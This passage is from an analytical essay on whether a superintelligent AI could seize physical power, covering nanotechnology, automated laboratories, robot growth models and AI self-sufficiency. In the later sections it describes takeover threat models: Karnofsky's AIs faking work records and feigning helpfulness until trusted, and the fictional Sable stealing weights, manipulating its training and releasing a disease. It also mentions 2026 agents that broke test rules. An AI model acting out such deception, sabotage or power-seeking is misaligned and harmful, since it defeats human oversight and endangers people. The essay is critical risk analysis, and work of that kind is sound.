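He thinks that people get only one try at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure kills them. The AI would get more tries, because a batch of proteins that does nothing would probably alarm no one and the AI could order another. If each round of ordering, mixing and measuring takes a week, it gets about fifty rounds a year. At that rate, the scenario would take one or more years, long enough for somebody to notice what the AI is doing or for its developer to replace it with a newer model.

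Kokotajlo and titotal argued about this timing in the comments on titotal's investigation. Kokotajlo accepted that ordinary human science would probably not produce nanofactories soon, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it within a few years. He put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50 per cent, and of one made from diamond-like material at about 5 per cent, though he admitted that he had no real basis for the 50 per cent figure. He thought so many minds would come up with clever ideas easily, so either computing or data from experiments would be the limit.

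titotal expected experiments to be the limit. If the AIs rely on people in a laboratory, the work goes at a human pace. If they want to do without people, they need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build and which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the people would only be carrying out instructions, and that the laboratory might take less than a year, or else a couple of years, but not more than a few.

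But he was assuming "an obedient human nation of servants", and he agreed that working in secret would be significantly harder. An AI that controls a nation already has most of what it would have to obtain under the strong claim. titotal asked why an AI with that much control over people would need nanotechnology at all. Kokotajlo put off the question of how the AIs would keep such a project secret, so the exchange offers little evidence about an AI that starts with a text channel.

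### Laboratories that run themselves

Automated laboratories have made progress since then. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that their robots at Berkeley had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined these results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. Many of the supposedly new materials were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified. An AI that never sees the sample would need the most help with identifying what was made.

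In February 2026 OpenAI described a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments to find a cheaper way to make a protein, and Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory ran them. The laboratory tried more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the cost fell by about 40 per cent. This supports Kokotajlo's view that an AI can direct laboratory work through messages. However, it took many trials to make a fairly modest improvement in a well-understood process. GPT-5 was not a superintelligence, though, and an AI has little reason to limit the number of trials when they are cheap.

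Anthropic announced a more impressive result in September 2026. The company said its model had helped find a previously unknown set of enzymes, proteins that speed up chemical reactions (Reuters, *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*). The New York Times then asked in a headline, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* A group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the model drew its conclusion from data that others had spent years collecting. That would still be useful science, but it would be closer to AlphaFold than to an AI working alone.

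### From proteins to harder machines

The premise about suppliers has the best support of the four, because companies do make proteins and DNA for strangers, though many check both the customers and the orders. More importantly, these companies sell the materials of living cells, so the first machines would have to be soft, wet and made largely of protein. The scenario therefore depends heavily on those machines being able to build something better.

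A self-copying machine weighing as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need about 60 doublings to become a tonne of machines. At one doubling an hour, that would take two and a half days. But a machine that copies itself is far harder to make than a protein that sticks to a target. In 2016 a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a bacterium with the smallest set of genes that could keep it growing and dividing. It still needed 473 genes, and the team did not know what 149 of them did.

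Drexler has long thought that proteins could lead to more capable machines. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechologies*, he argues that new AI tools for designing molecules have cleared the way for this, and adds that building with atomic precision doesn't require picking up atoms one at a time. titotal is doubtful, because a flexible protein machine shaking in warm water seems a worse holder for a delicate tool than a computer-controlled instrument. The protein machine also doesn't solve the chemical problems. In the collaboration's simulations, two carbon-carrying tools that met face to face would fuse, and a tool could also ruin itself by pulling hydrogen off its neighbour.

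Some critics argue that no microscopic machine could both reproduce in the open and work in a fundamentally better way than life does. They reason that small parts stick to each other unless liquid keeps them apart, so the machine must be full of water. Controlled chemistry in water needs flexible molecules that grip and release other molecules, and those are enzymes. Enzymes shake constantly at ordinary temperatures, so a rigid arm cannot use them to place anything precisely. Building in diamond needs a near-perfect vacuum and very reactive ingredients that would destroy the enzymes. A machine with a diamond shell would also have trouble opening it to reproduce. They conclude that a machine that met all these requirements would contain everything a cell has, plus an unnecessary mechanical arm.

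In 2003, the chemist Richard Smalley made a related argument against Drexler, that placing atoms precisely would take something very much like an enzyme. The 2026 experiments are evidence against this as a general rule, because their tools are small, rigid molecules that look nothing like enzymes. They do not refute the newer argument, because they took place in extreme cold on a carefully cleaned surface, and nobody has shown how a free-living machine could maintain those conditions on its own.

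Readers of the newer argument replied that it deals with each design change separately, when a good designer would make several at once. For example, electricity or mechanical force could cross into a sealed vacuum chamber without the energy-carrying molecules that cells use. Or an AI could use living cells for growth and dry machines for the products that cells can't make. That plan would be slower and more visible than Yudkowsky's, because the dry machines would need looking after.

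Yudkowsky thinks evolution never explored most of what is physically possible. Evolution works through small changes that each have to be useful, so it rarely reaches designs such as a freely turning wheel. He also compares the weaker forces that hold cells together to static cling. titotal objected that the chains in proteins have strong bonds too, and that enzymes work because they are flexible. Both can be right, since a material may be stronger than protein and still be worse for building a machine that has to do chemistry. Engineers have made many things that evolution did not, but they made them in factories with large tools, and products such as aeroplanes don't have to build copies of themselves.

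### Is it a lower bound?

Yudkowsky usually replies to such objections that the scenario is only a lower bound, because something much smarter than him would think of something better. Refuting the details therefore doesn't refute the claim that a superintelligence would win. titotal agrees with this logic and examined only one proposed weapon, without claiming to disprove AI risk as a whole.

But a lower bound on what an AI can do has to be something it could do. Yudkowsky refers to detailed analysis, mainly Drexler's, of what nanotechnology should physically allow. That analysis is about whether certain machines could exist and run, and is much weaker evidence that anyone could build them in a week, starting with a text channel and a parcel of proteins. Even Kokotajlo, who thinks it 80 per cent likely that a self-copying diamond-like nanofactory is possible in principle, gave his million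 superintelligences only a 5 per cent chance of building one.

titotal's readers disagreed about how far the failure of one example should lower anyone's confidence in the general claim. The answer depends on why they believed it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives the nanotechnology route a 60 per cent chance and thinks that, if it fails, there is a 30 per cent chance that some other route works. Overall, that person gives the AI a 72 per cent chance (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). On learning that the nanotechnology route is impossible, the person should drop to 30 per cent. Someone who gave the other routes 95 per cent would only go from 98 to 95.

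Yudkowsky reasons like the second person. That is consistent, but his confidence then has to come from the other routes or from a general belief about intelligence, and the nanotechnology story adds almost nothing to it. Most of the other routes people mention are less exotic. For instance, several critics who think self-copying nanobots aren't worth worrying about are seriously concerned about engineered diseases. But an AI that killed people with a disease would still need some other way to run power stations and make computer chips, so it would lack the independence that the nanomachines were supposed to provide.

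### Where thinking is enough

In mathematics, an AI can make discoveries without a laboratory. A careful reader can check whether a proof is valid, and so can a computer if the proof is written in a programming language such as Lean, which is exact enough for a program to check every step. An AI that writes proofs in Lean can make many mistakes and learn from each within moments, without a person checking its work.

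Progress in mathematics has been correspondingly quick. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says that the results without one could contain errors, and mathematicians had had only days to read the manuscripts. Even with a Lean proof, a person has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims.

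Maximalists can reasonably take this as evidence that thought alone can go far beyond what people have managed, wherever answers are easy to check. Checking is nearly as easy in programming and in designing a bridge with well-tested equations. A simulation of a new molecular machine can also finish in seconds, but two simulations of the carbon tool gave opposite results, and there was no equivalent of Lean for checking which was right.

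## Obtaining power, factories and robots

An AI that cannot invent self-copying nanomachines has to rely on machinery that people have already built. That makes Aaronson's three requirements relevant again: electricity, interfaces to the physical world and, probably, human allies. How hard these are to get depends on how many people are needed to keep the machinery running and how soon robots could do their work.

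Electricity is the most urgent need, since an AI stops as soon as its computers lose power. LK2, a commenter on Aaronson's post, expected a major war or a general decline to end the danger, because people would save the remaining power for hospitals and lighting. That argument holds as long as people control the power supply and hospitals can run without the AI.

Aaronson said the past few years had taught him that artistic and intellectual work is much easier to automate than reliable action in the physical world, although an earlier generation expected machines to take over manual work first. An AI may therefore be able to design a power station years before it can use a robot to repair one.

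### What keeps an AI running

Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposed testing AIs' independence by asking whether they could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Her post on Planned Obsolescence describes the work this would involve. Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. More efficient software could make room for extra copies for a while, but eventually the AIs would need more chips. To make them, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch circuits into these with lithography machines, which print patterns using light. They would also need new data centres and power stations, and substitutes for any material that ran short.

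Seizing one important factory would not be enough. Another of Aaronson's commenters pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips, relies on equipment and materials from the United States and Japan. Neither an army nor an AI could keep making the best chips just by capturing its plants.

An AI that killed everyone before passing Cotra's test would therefore destroy its own supply. It might keep running for a while. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of its remaining chips broke down each year. After ten years it would still have about 35 per cent of them (0.9^10), provided the electricity stayed on. The grid would probably fail much sooner, since nobody would be there to deliver fuel or repair lines brought down by storms. Cotra allows that the AIs might find a creative way to build the robots they lacked in time, but an AI with long-term goals would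 have a strong reason not to risk it.

This protects people from early extinction, but much less from losing control. Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly rule the world while people kept doing essential physical jobs for them. The AIs could also manipulate or coerce people into building whatever was missing.

### The people it cannot yet replace

Nobody seems to have counted how many people today's AIs depend on. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain the current AI population. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, agrees with her in the same discussion.

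Cotra and Lee differ over how fast the number of humans needed could fall. Cotra asked about a half-automated world in which AIs make all the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do whatever the robots can't. She thought millions of robots might then need only thousands of humans. Lee thought it would take far more, because the jobs robots can't do are spread across the planet, and every site could still need a person even if robots did 99 per cent of each job. Someone would have to be at an essential mine in Chile when a machine jams, and other people would have to climb telephone poles and crawl under floors to connect cables.

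The smallest published design for a machine economy also depends at first on imported chips. Centauri Dreams' *A Vision to Bootstrap the Solar System Economy* (2017) describes a proposal to send 8 tonnes of robots and equipment to the Moon, where they would make more of themselves under remote control from Earth. They would be almost self-replicating, but Earth would supply their microelectronics. According to Centauri Dreams, by the fourth generation, about eight years after the start, the lunar industry should be large enough to support its own chip plants and need no further shipments. The proposal is a paper study, but it suggests that the starting equipment could be tiny if somebody outside kept sending the parts that are hardest to make, which are the chips an AI needs to run.

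Chip plants also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks it is quite possible that the rest of humanity would need decades to restart production, because thousands of workers know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable. She adds that a very capable AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Her answer is convincing for plants that AIs already help to run, but less convincing for an AI with only a text channel, which would have no machines to practise on.

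Cotra thinks a fully self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he allows a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens. Much of the gap comes from a disagreement about whether robots are limited mainly by their software or their hardware.

The case that robots are limited by their brains rather than their hardware is that people have long done skilled work through machines. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that surgeons operate through them. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost.) Amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that has no sense of touch. If a person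 can do a job through crude hardware, an AI that controls hardware as well as a person should be able to do it too.

Lee's case is about cost and repair. A human body works for decades in varied conditions and heals when cut. A robot whose elbow motor fails after a week is useless to a business, however cleverly it moves. Lee recalls visiting Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well, and he expected to see them everywhere soon. Six years later the company was much bigger, but its robots still weren't everywhere. The use of remote manipulators doesn't refute this objection because, as Binder himself says, people only used them where nobody could be physically present, and there even a slow, expensive machine can be worth having.

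Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people whom an AI had threatened or won over could keep it running. Aaronson's requirement of human allies would then be much easier to meet.

### How fast could robots multiply?

Cotra roughly estimates that companies were making thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year in 2026, and she grants that the robots are not very useful yet. Simple models are already cheap. Binder reports that the Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500.

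Suppose the world had 100,000 capable robots and an AI wanted a billion. It would have to multiply their number by 10,000, which takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3, doublings. The time this takes depends entirely on the length of each doubling:

| Time per doubling | From 100,000 robots to a billion |
|---|---|
| Six years | 80 years |
| One year | 13 years |
| One month | 13 months |

The six-year figure is the most recent doubling time for the world's robots of all kinds, according to *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. Forethought estimates that the number of robots could initially double in about a year if AIs controlled them as well as people control their own bodies. It bases this partly on American manufacturers, whose buildings and machines in 2022 were worth about twice as much as that year's output.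 If all that output were new machinery, the stock would double in roughly two years, and better management by AI might cut that time by half or more.

The other estimate starts from a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But new factories take one or two years to build, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, so Forethought again estimates about a year. Both estimates are crude. The first assumes that everything factories make can be used to build more factories, but much of American manufacturing output is food, medicine and cars.

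*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series that Damon Binder published in 2026, handles this better by tracking what each industry needs from every other. The idea is easiest to see with a single industry. Suppose each dollar of yearly output uses up a dollars of materials and energy and d dollars of worn-out equipment, and requires a stock of k dollars of buildings and machines. If everything left over goes into new equipment, the industry grows at the rate

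g = (1 − a − d) / k

If a is 0.4, d is 0.1 and k is 0.8 (all invented values), g is 0.625 a year and output doubles every 1.1 years (the natural logarithm of 2 divided by g). Binder solved the same problem for 398 American industries at once, assuming that robots and AIs did all the work using present methods. This table shows how his doubling time changes as he adds complications. It assumes that every plant runs around the clock except for realistic maintenance.

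| What the model includes | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months |
| The cost of robots and AI chips | 11 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months |
| Delays in building and installation | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months |

Energy matters more than the robots, which are a small part of the cost. If the machine economy ran on solar power and batteries at the prices expected for 2030, it would double in about 18 months, compared with about 11 on fossil fuels. These figures don't allow for delays or consumption. A later instalment of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that the estimates are too slow because they assume today's methods, which people designed around human workers and expensive labour.

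Lee's worry about repairs can be added to the same calculation. If the number of robots would double every year without breakdowns, they build new ones at a rate of 0.69 per robot per year. If they last L years on average, breakdowns remove 1/L of them each year. With an average life of five years, their number still doubles about every 17 months. With an average life of less than about 17 months, they wear out faster than they can build replacements, so they never multiply.

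Growth could also speed up along the way. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. If it takes three doublings, going from 100,000 robots to a billion would take less than six years instead of thirteen, and if it takes five, a little over eight. Forethought bases its fastest conceivable pace on animal populations, which can double in days for fruit flies and in about six weeks for rats. One doubling a month is therefore a guess about a mature technology, and there is no evidence that the first self-building factories could do it.

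A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* takes the animals more literally, imagining masses of fruit-fly-like creatures that merge through metamorphosis into large "biorobots", which then build ordinary mines and factories. This would avoid the worldwide supply chains that chips and motors need, but it would require a mastery of biology that nobody is close to, much as the nanotechnology story requires a mastery of chemistry.

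Growth would be slower at the start than in later doublings, because today's economy makes many consumer goods and few of the machines that make machines. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that, after full automation, electricity production would take about four years to double. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year and reach hundreds of millions by the eighth. As a check, Binder cites Epoch AI, which found it plausible that companies could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. If they made 20,000 in 2026, output would have to double every six months to reach even the lower figure. Epoch found that output of established kinds of robot has taken 10 to 16 months to double.

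Some economists expect much less. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that bottleneck tasks, which they call "weak links", will restrain any explosion in growth. Binder replies that workers can move to the bottleneck tasks. If people still had to do one task in twenty, everyone who had been doing the other nineteen could switch to it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again.

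That is a good reply for an economy in which people want the growth and are willing to change jobs. It does not help an AI that is acting against them, because the twentieth task would be the one thing people could refuse to do. Every estimate in this debate has the same problem. Forethought and Binder both describe a society that has chosen to build robots as fast as it can, with investors, building crews and governments cooperating openly. Their results are fair evidence of how quickly an AI's physical power could grow after people had given it control of industry, but little evidence of how it could get that control through a text channel. The two estimates are also not fully independent, since Binder thanks one of Forethought's researchers for comments.

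One of Binder's results does favour the maximalist. In his model of a self-contained robot industry that grows from a yearly investment, the size of the investment matters surprisingly little. Total output doubles in about five years if the investment is 13 per cent of GDP each year, and in about twelve if it is 0.1 per cent. A hidden robot industry could therefore start small without losing much time, but 0.1 per cent of American GDP is around $30 billion a year. An AI would have to earn or steal that much and spend it on factories without raising questions about their purpose.

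### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

The main reply to this is that an AI need not act alone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the best-known version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He summarises the usual case about superhuman cunning, then sets it aside and argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it.

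Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so the computers used for training could run many copies. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that did the training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, or they could run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 5 per cent of the world's working-age population, and each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist or engineer. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

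Based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion* for a current server with eight AI chips, 300 million copies would need about a million servers. These would cost roughly $425 billion and use 12 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a dozen large nuclear reactors produce. This calculation uses Karnofsky's estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. Binder's central estimate is ten times as large, which would multiply all three figures by ten, while more efficient chips and software would reduce them. Nobody could secretly assemble enough hardware for this many copies today, so people would have to build most of it on purpose.

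In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies run enormous numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and put them to work in management, research, vehicles and perhaps weapons. The AIs mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to act together. But people could attack or switch off the few places that hold most of the servers, so the AIs need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely. Human allies could buy it in their own names, in return for money or a promise of good treatment later. Or the AIs could fake their work records and use a company's own data centre while its managers believed the AIs were doing profitable work.

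Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that the AIs all want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate, and he postpones the question of why they would want to. His argument depends heavily on both assumptions, because 300 million copies that disagreed or reported each other would not act as an army. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated without anyone telling them to, but they all came from one company and were trying to pass the same test.

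He has since put more weight on this difficulty. In a 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would be about coordination, for instance between AIs at different companies. Numbers can also help the defenders. If several careful companies have trustworthy AIs, these could watch for rogue ones, and he thinks the side with 90 per cent of the resources usually wins. (Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife co-founded, so he has a large financial stake in one such company.)

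The 2022 essay also covers the case in which people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. Karnofsky thinks this is in many ways more dangerous, because a single escaped AI would meet little competition for the world's computers. It could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then recruit allies and earn money until it had a huge number of copies. This scenario is the strong claim with a less intelligent AI, so it faces all the earlier difficulties with identity checks, the size of models and people who report odd requests. Karnofsky's main scenario avoids these difficulties because people supply the computers.

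### Putting AI in charge

Kosoy replied to Aaronson that takeover from minimal resources is a minor point, because people will gradually put AI in charge anyway. She expected quick fixes to be easy to find after each accident, because an AI still too weak to overpower people has every incentive to cooperate. People would therefore see the least reason to change course when doing so would be easiest.

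Her argument assumes that AI improves slowly, though she said nobody knew enough to predict whether it would. If AI improved suddenly, the starting resources would matter more because there would be no time for a handover.

Karnofsky made the same point about incentives in the 2025 interview. He thinks that in many ways the best strategy for a hostile AI would be to do nothing hostile and be as helpful and honest as possible until it was writing everyone's code and running everything. By then, "things are over before they start". He admitted that this puts people who worry about AI in an almost impossible position, because they have no convincing evidence to show anyone else if the AI never misbehaves.

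It also makes his theory hard to test, since a loyal AI and a patient traitor would both behave perfectly. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that real AIs, or at least the ones that got caught, are not this patient. Agents carelessly broke rules for small advantages on tests, when a schemer would have followed them.

People would probably take orders from AI before robots replaced them. Forethought thinks AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold by bringing ordinary workers' performance closer to that of the best, running firms better and moving office workers into manual jobs. A guest on Luisa Rodriguez's podcast imagines superintelligences coaching unskilled workers through construction tasks by phone. Whoever built such an economy first would gain great economic and military advantages, so there would be enormous pressure to build one. Lee hopes people would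 not put up with living this way, but many delivery drivers already follow an app's directions all day because they agreed to do so as part of a job.

Since 2025 some researchers have worried less about betrayal than about people slowly losing influence, which they call gradual disempowerment. This could happen even if no AI sought power. In politics, Binder explains, governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some power over their rulers. If machines produced the wealth and fought the wars, citizens would lose that power. He compares the result to states that live on oil money and can ignore their people.

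The comparison is a fair warning, though Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. People who already have strong institutions might keep them. Binder doesn't think the outcome is inevitable either, but he expects competition to make refusal difficult, because a country that banned the robots would fall behind its neighbours in wealth and weapons. If production doubles every year, a country with a two-year lead produces four times as much as its rival.

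A gradual handover would at least give people many opportunities to stop it. They could keep power stations under manual control, require human approval for important decisions, or forbid AIs to own property. Whether they would do so depends on politics, not on whether a superintelligence could build a factory through a text channel.

### Which arguments need the strong claim?

One of Aaronson's commenters, ultimaniacy, argued that without a sudden takeoff that kills everyone by default, AI risk "stops being the supremely important risk" and becomes one of many hard-to-predict dangers. The first half of this is partly right, because without a sudden takeover people can learn by trial and error, as they do with other technologies. But several arguments for taking AI extremely seriously don't rely on the strong claim.

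| Argument | Needs the strong claim? | What it depends on instead |
|---|---|---|
| A confined AI takes over soon after people switch it on | Yes | |
| A huge population of AIs turns on people | No | Shared aims, and computers that people have built |
| People hand over control step by step | No | Competition and convenience |
| A small group uses AI to seize power or cause a disaster | No | Access to capable AI |

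Yudkowsky's argument that people get only one try at controlling a superintelligence depends less clearly on the strong claim. It requires a point after which nobody can correct a mistake, but a gradual handover could also lead to such a point. The strong claim adds that the point could come immediately, with no useful practice beforehand.

If the strong claim is false, people should get more warning. An AI that needs factories and allies has to buy land, order equipment and contact people, all of which others can notice. Cotra thinks any model that tried to take over in the near future would have to work towards self-sufficiency, and she suggests watching AIs for signs of this. The number of people needed to keep AI running would be a useful measure of how much time was left.

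There should also be more chances to correct mistakes. If an AI makes five clumsy attempts before it is strong enough to succeed, and each has an even chance of coming to light, the probability that people notice at least one is about 97 per cent. But a patient AI of the kind Karnofsky describes would make no such attempts, so the extra time only helps if people use it to test and restrict AIs before anything goes wrong. Karnofsky wants to make takeover extremely hard while AIs are still roughly at human level. He thinks even a few months of reliable work from such AIs could equal millions of person-years of research, including safety research. He also warned in 2022 that signs of trouble might not help much, because civil wars have warning signs too and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly.

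Finally, who controls AI would matter more. Aaronson expected decades between AI that could destroy the world with human help and AI that could do so without it. Kokotajlo put the gap at about a year, and thought there was something like a 5 per cent chance that people would destroy the world with AI during it. If that yearly risk continued for thirty years, the total risk would be about 79 per cent (1 − 0.95³⁰). At a tenth of the yearly risk, it would still be about 14 per cent. Neither man proposed a constant risk, and defences might improve quickly. But if Aaronson is right about the bottlenecks, the main danger for decades would be what people did with AI, and restricting who could use the most capable systems might matter more than containing an AI.

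## How the dispute has been presented to the public

Few people first meet the strong claim as a list of steps that an AI would have to complete. They usually meet it in a story about one particular AI, or in a description of rival camps. Aaronson presented it the second way in 2022, as the last of eight differences between Orthodox and Reform believers. These were the other seven:

| Subject | Orthodox view | Reform view |
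|---|---|---|
| Who decides the outcome | A few elite engineers, over a decade or two | Almost everyone, since wars and politics affect who builds AI |
| The public | Most people can't understand the issue | Winning broad support is close to a moral duty |
| Main danger | An AI that deceives people in pursuit of strange goals | Bad people with powerful AI, at least as much |
| Research on existing AI | Of limited interest | One of the only ways to test ideas about safety |
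| Speed | An AI turns deadly within hours or days | People see the disaster coming for decades and fail to stop it |
| A "pivotal act" that prevents dangerous AI, such as worldwide surveillance | Perhaps necessary | Might cause the disaster it should prevent |
| Mainstream science | Too slow, so its norms have to go | An ally to win over |

Kokotajlo, who answered for the Orthodox side, thought the first four descriptions were a bit biased but basically right. He called the rest, including the eighth, unfair. For instance, he said Orthodox people would love mainstream science to take up the problem, but he doubted it could change quickly enough.

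On LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, readers argued mostly about the labels. One thought Aaronson had put some long-standing divisions into words. Another suggested that a Reform option might let people take AI risk seriously without joining something that seemed radical. A third compared the two camps to personality types, which are crude but still teach people that not everyone thinks alike.

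The harshest critic on LessWrong thought the labels were good only for dividing people. This reader complained that Aaronson had invented two groups, given one an old-fashioned-sounding name, and joined the other, more flattering one in the same post. The religious comparison also suited people who dismiss the whole subject. Hyman Rosen commented under Aaronson's post that he liked it because in Judaism, too, both sides are wrong. Aaronson had tried to preempt such dismissals by pointing out that technology progresses whether or not anyone believes in it.

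Another commenter told Aaronson that his contrasts split the real groups instead of separating them, since many people who don't expect doom are still wary of public campaigns. Ilio sided with Reform on five of the contrasts, the Orthodox on two and neither on one. A reader on the EA Forum agreed with one side on six and the other on two.

Mixed positions like these are unsurprising, because someone's opinion about laboratories and factories has little to do with their opinion about whether the public should have a say. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, published a book for the general public three years after Aaronson wrote that the Orthodox see little value in public outreach, and they were as maximalist as ever about physical power. The labels do encourage people to treat the eight questions as a package. One EA Forum reader worried that people would move towards whichever named position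 was nearest. Somebody who joined the Reform camp for its view of the public might well adopt its view of bottlenecks too.

### Tell a story or decline to

Maximalists look evasive if they decline to say exactly how a superintelligence would win, but if they tell a concrete story, critics can attack it detail by detail.

In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that each detail of a story about the future is another chance to be wrong. They also expect the real future to be full of odd details that no reader would believe, much as someone in 1925 would have struggled to believe in social media. They therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

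*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* defends declining to say how a superintelligence would kill us. It repeats the chess argument with the engine Stockfish, whose victory anyone can predict without knowing its moves. Transformer's *Book Review*, though otherwise quite critical, praises the book's explanation of why it is futile to guess the method, which compares us to the Aztecs facing guns. But I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* considers it a weakness that the book is vague about how we die, because readers usually want specifics before they believe something.

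The chess argument works because Stockfish has won a huge number of games against people. No superintelligence has such a record against humanity, so anyone who declines to describe how one would win needs other evidence that it could. The Aztec example is also doubtful. In a discussion of intelligence and political power on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, a reader noted that Cortés's men, like the Aztecs, fought mostly with swords and spears, though the Spanish ones were made of better materials. The reader credited the victory mainly to politics, tactics and discipline. Cortés also had thousands of local allies, so his conquest illustrates Aaronson's list of requirements better than it illustrates unimaginable weapons.

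Yudkowsky's parable *That Alien Message* is set in an invented universe, so nobody can check whether the aliens' laboratories would have filled the humans' orders. It also puts the reader on the side of the confined minds, who are the humans. They are clever and patient, and the aliens could switch them off at any moment, so their escape seems justified as well as easy.

Arthur Frost adapted the story for an animated video in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the script. Frost left out the sentence about the webcam and the falling apple, which titotal had criticised at length the year before. He also presented the limit on what one bit can reveal as strict, though it holds only on average.

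His humans still escape with a few emails and some made-to-order proteins, after preparing for a million years of their own time. A viewer who forgets the preparation will come away with roughly the story Aaronson had complained about.

Yudkowsky's nanotechnology examples show the drawback of being concrete. He offered them as one way an AI might win, for people who could not imagine any. Whatever their technical merits, they became the part of his argument that critics remember best. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, reminded Guardian readers that Yudkowsky had once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". He fairly added that someone can be overconfident, inconsistent and a serial doom-monger and still be right. The failed forecast is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's confidence less, but it doesn't make his arguments any worse.

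### Sable and its reviewers

Yudkowsky has good reason to trust stories, since hundreds of thousands of people read his Harry Potter fan fiction. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Alexander recalls doubting that writing it was a sensible use of Yudkowsky's time, but bright students still tell him in private that it brought them to AI safety. The magazine Arc quotes his older joke that the future of the human species is in the hands of someone who writes crossover fan fiction.

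The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, is a story in which a fictional company called Galvanic has its new AI, Sable, work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* collects passages on how Sable thinks. Sable reasons in vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and gets through more than a trillion of them in one night. If each vector counted as one word, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think as much. Sable could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, but holds back to avoid attention.

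Sable also finds a way to plan around Galvanic's safeguards. According to Alexander's summary, it shapes its own training so that its aims carry over into the version Galvanic sells. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, and others break into cryptocurrency accounts and rent computers. They also recruit people, including some who think Sable is their boyfriend. Then Sable releases a disease that looks like a light cold and gives people about twelve kinds of cancer a month later. Desperate for cures, people give Sable enormous amounts of computing power and put AI to work throughout the economy. Once Sable has enough robots, or nanotechnology if that comes first, it no longer needs humans.

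Sable doesn't kill everybody at the start because nobody would be left to maintain the data centres and keep the power on. It spends most of the story collecting the power supply, interfaces and allied humans that Aaronson said an AI would need. The story is therefore much closer to his view than the old one about emailed nanobots was. But Yudkowsky and Soares had not adopted that view. On the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, they explain that they wanted an "especially slow and comprehensible" scenario among the plausible ones, and made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge. They describe the ending as their actual best guess about what is physically possible.

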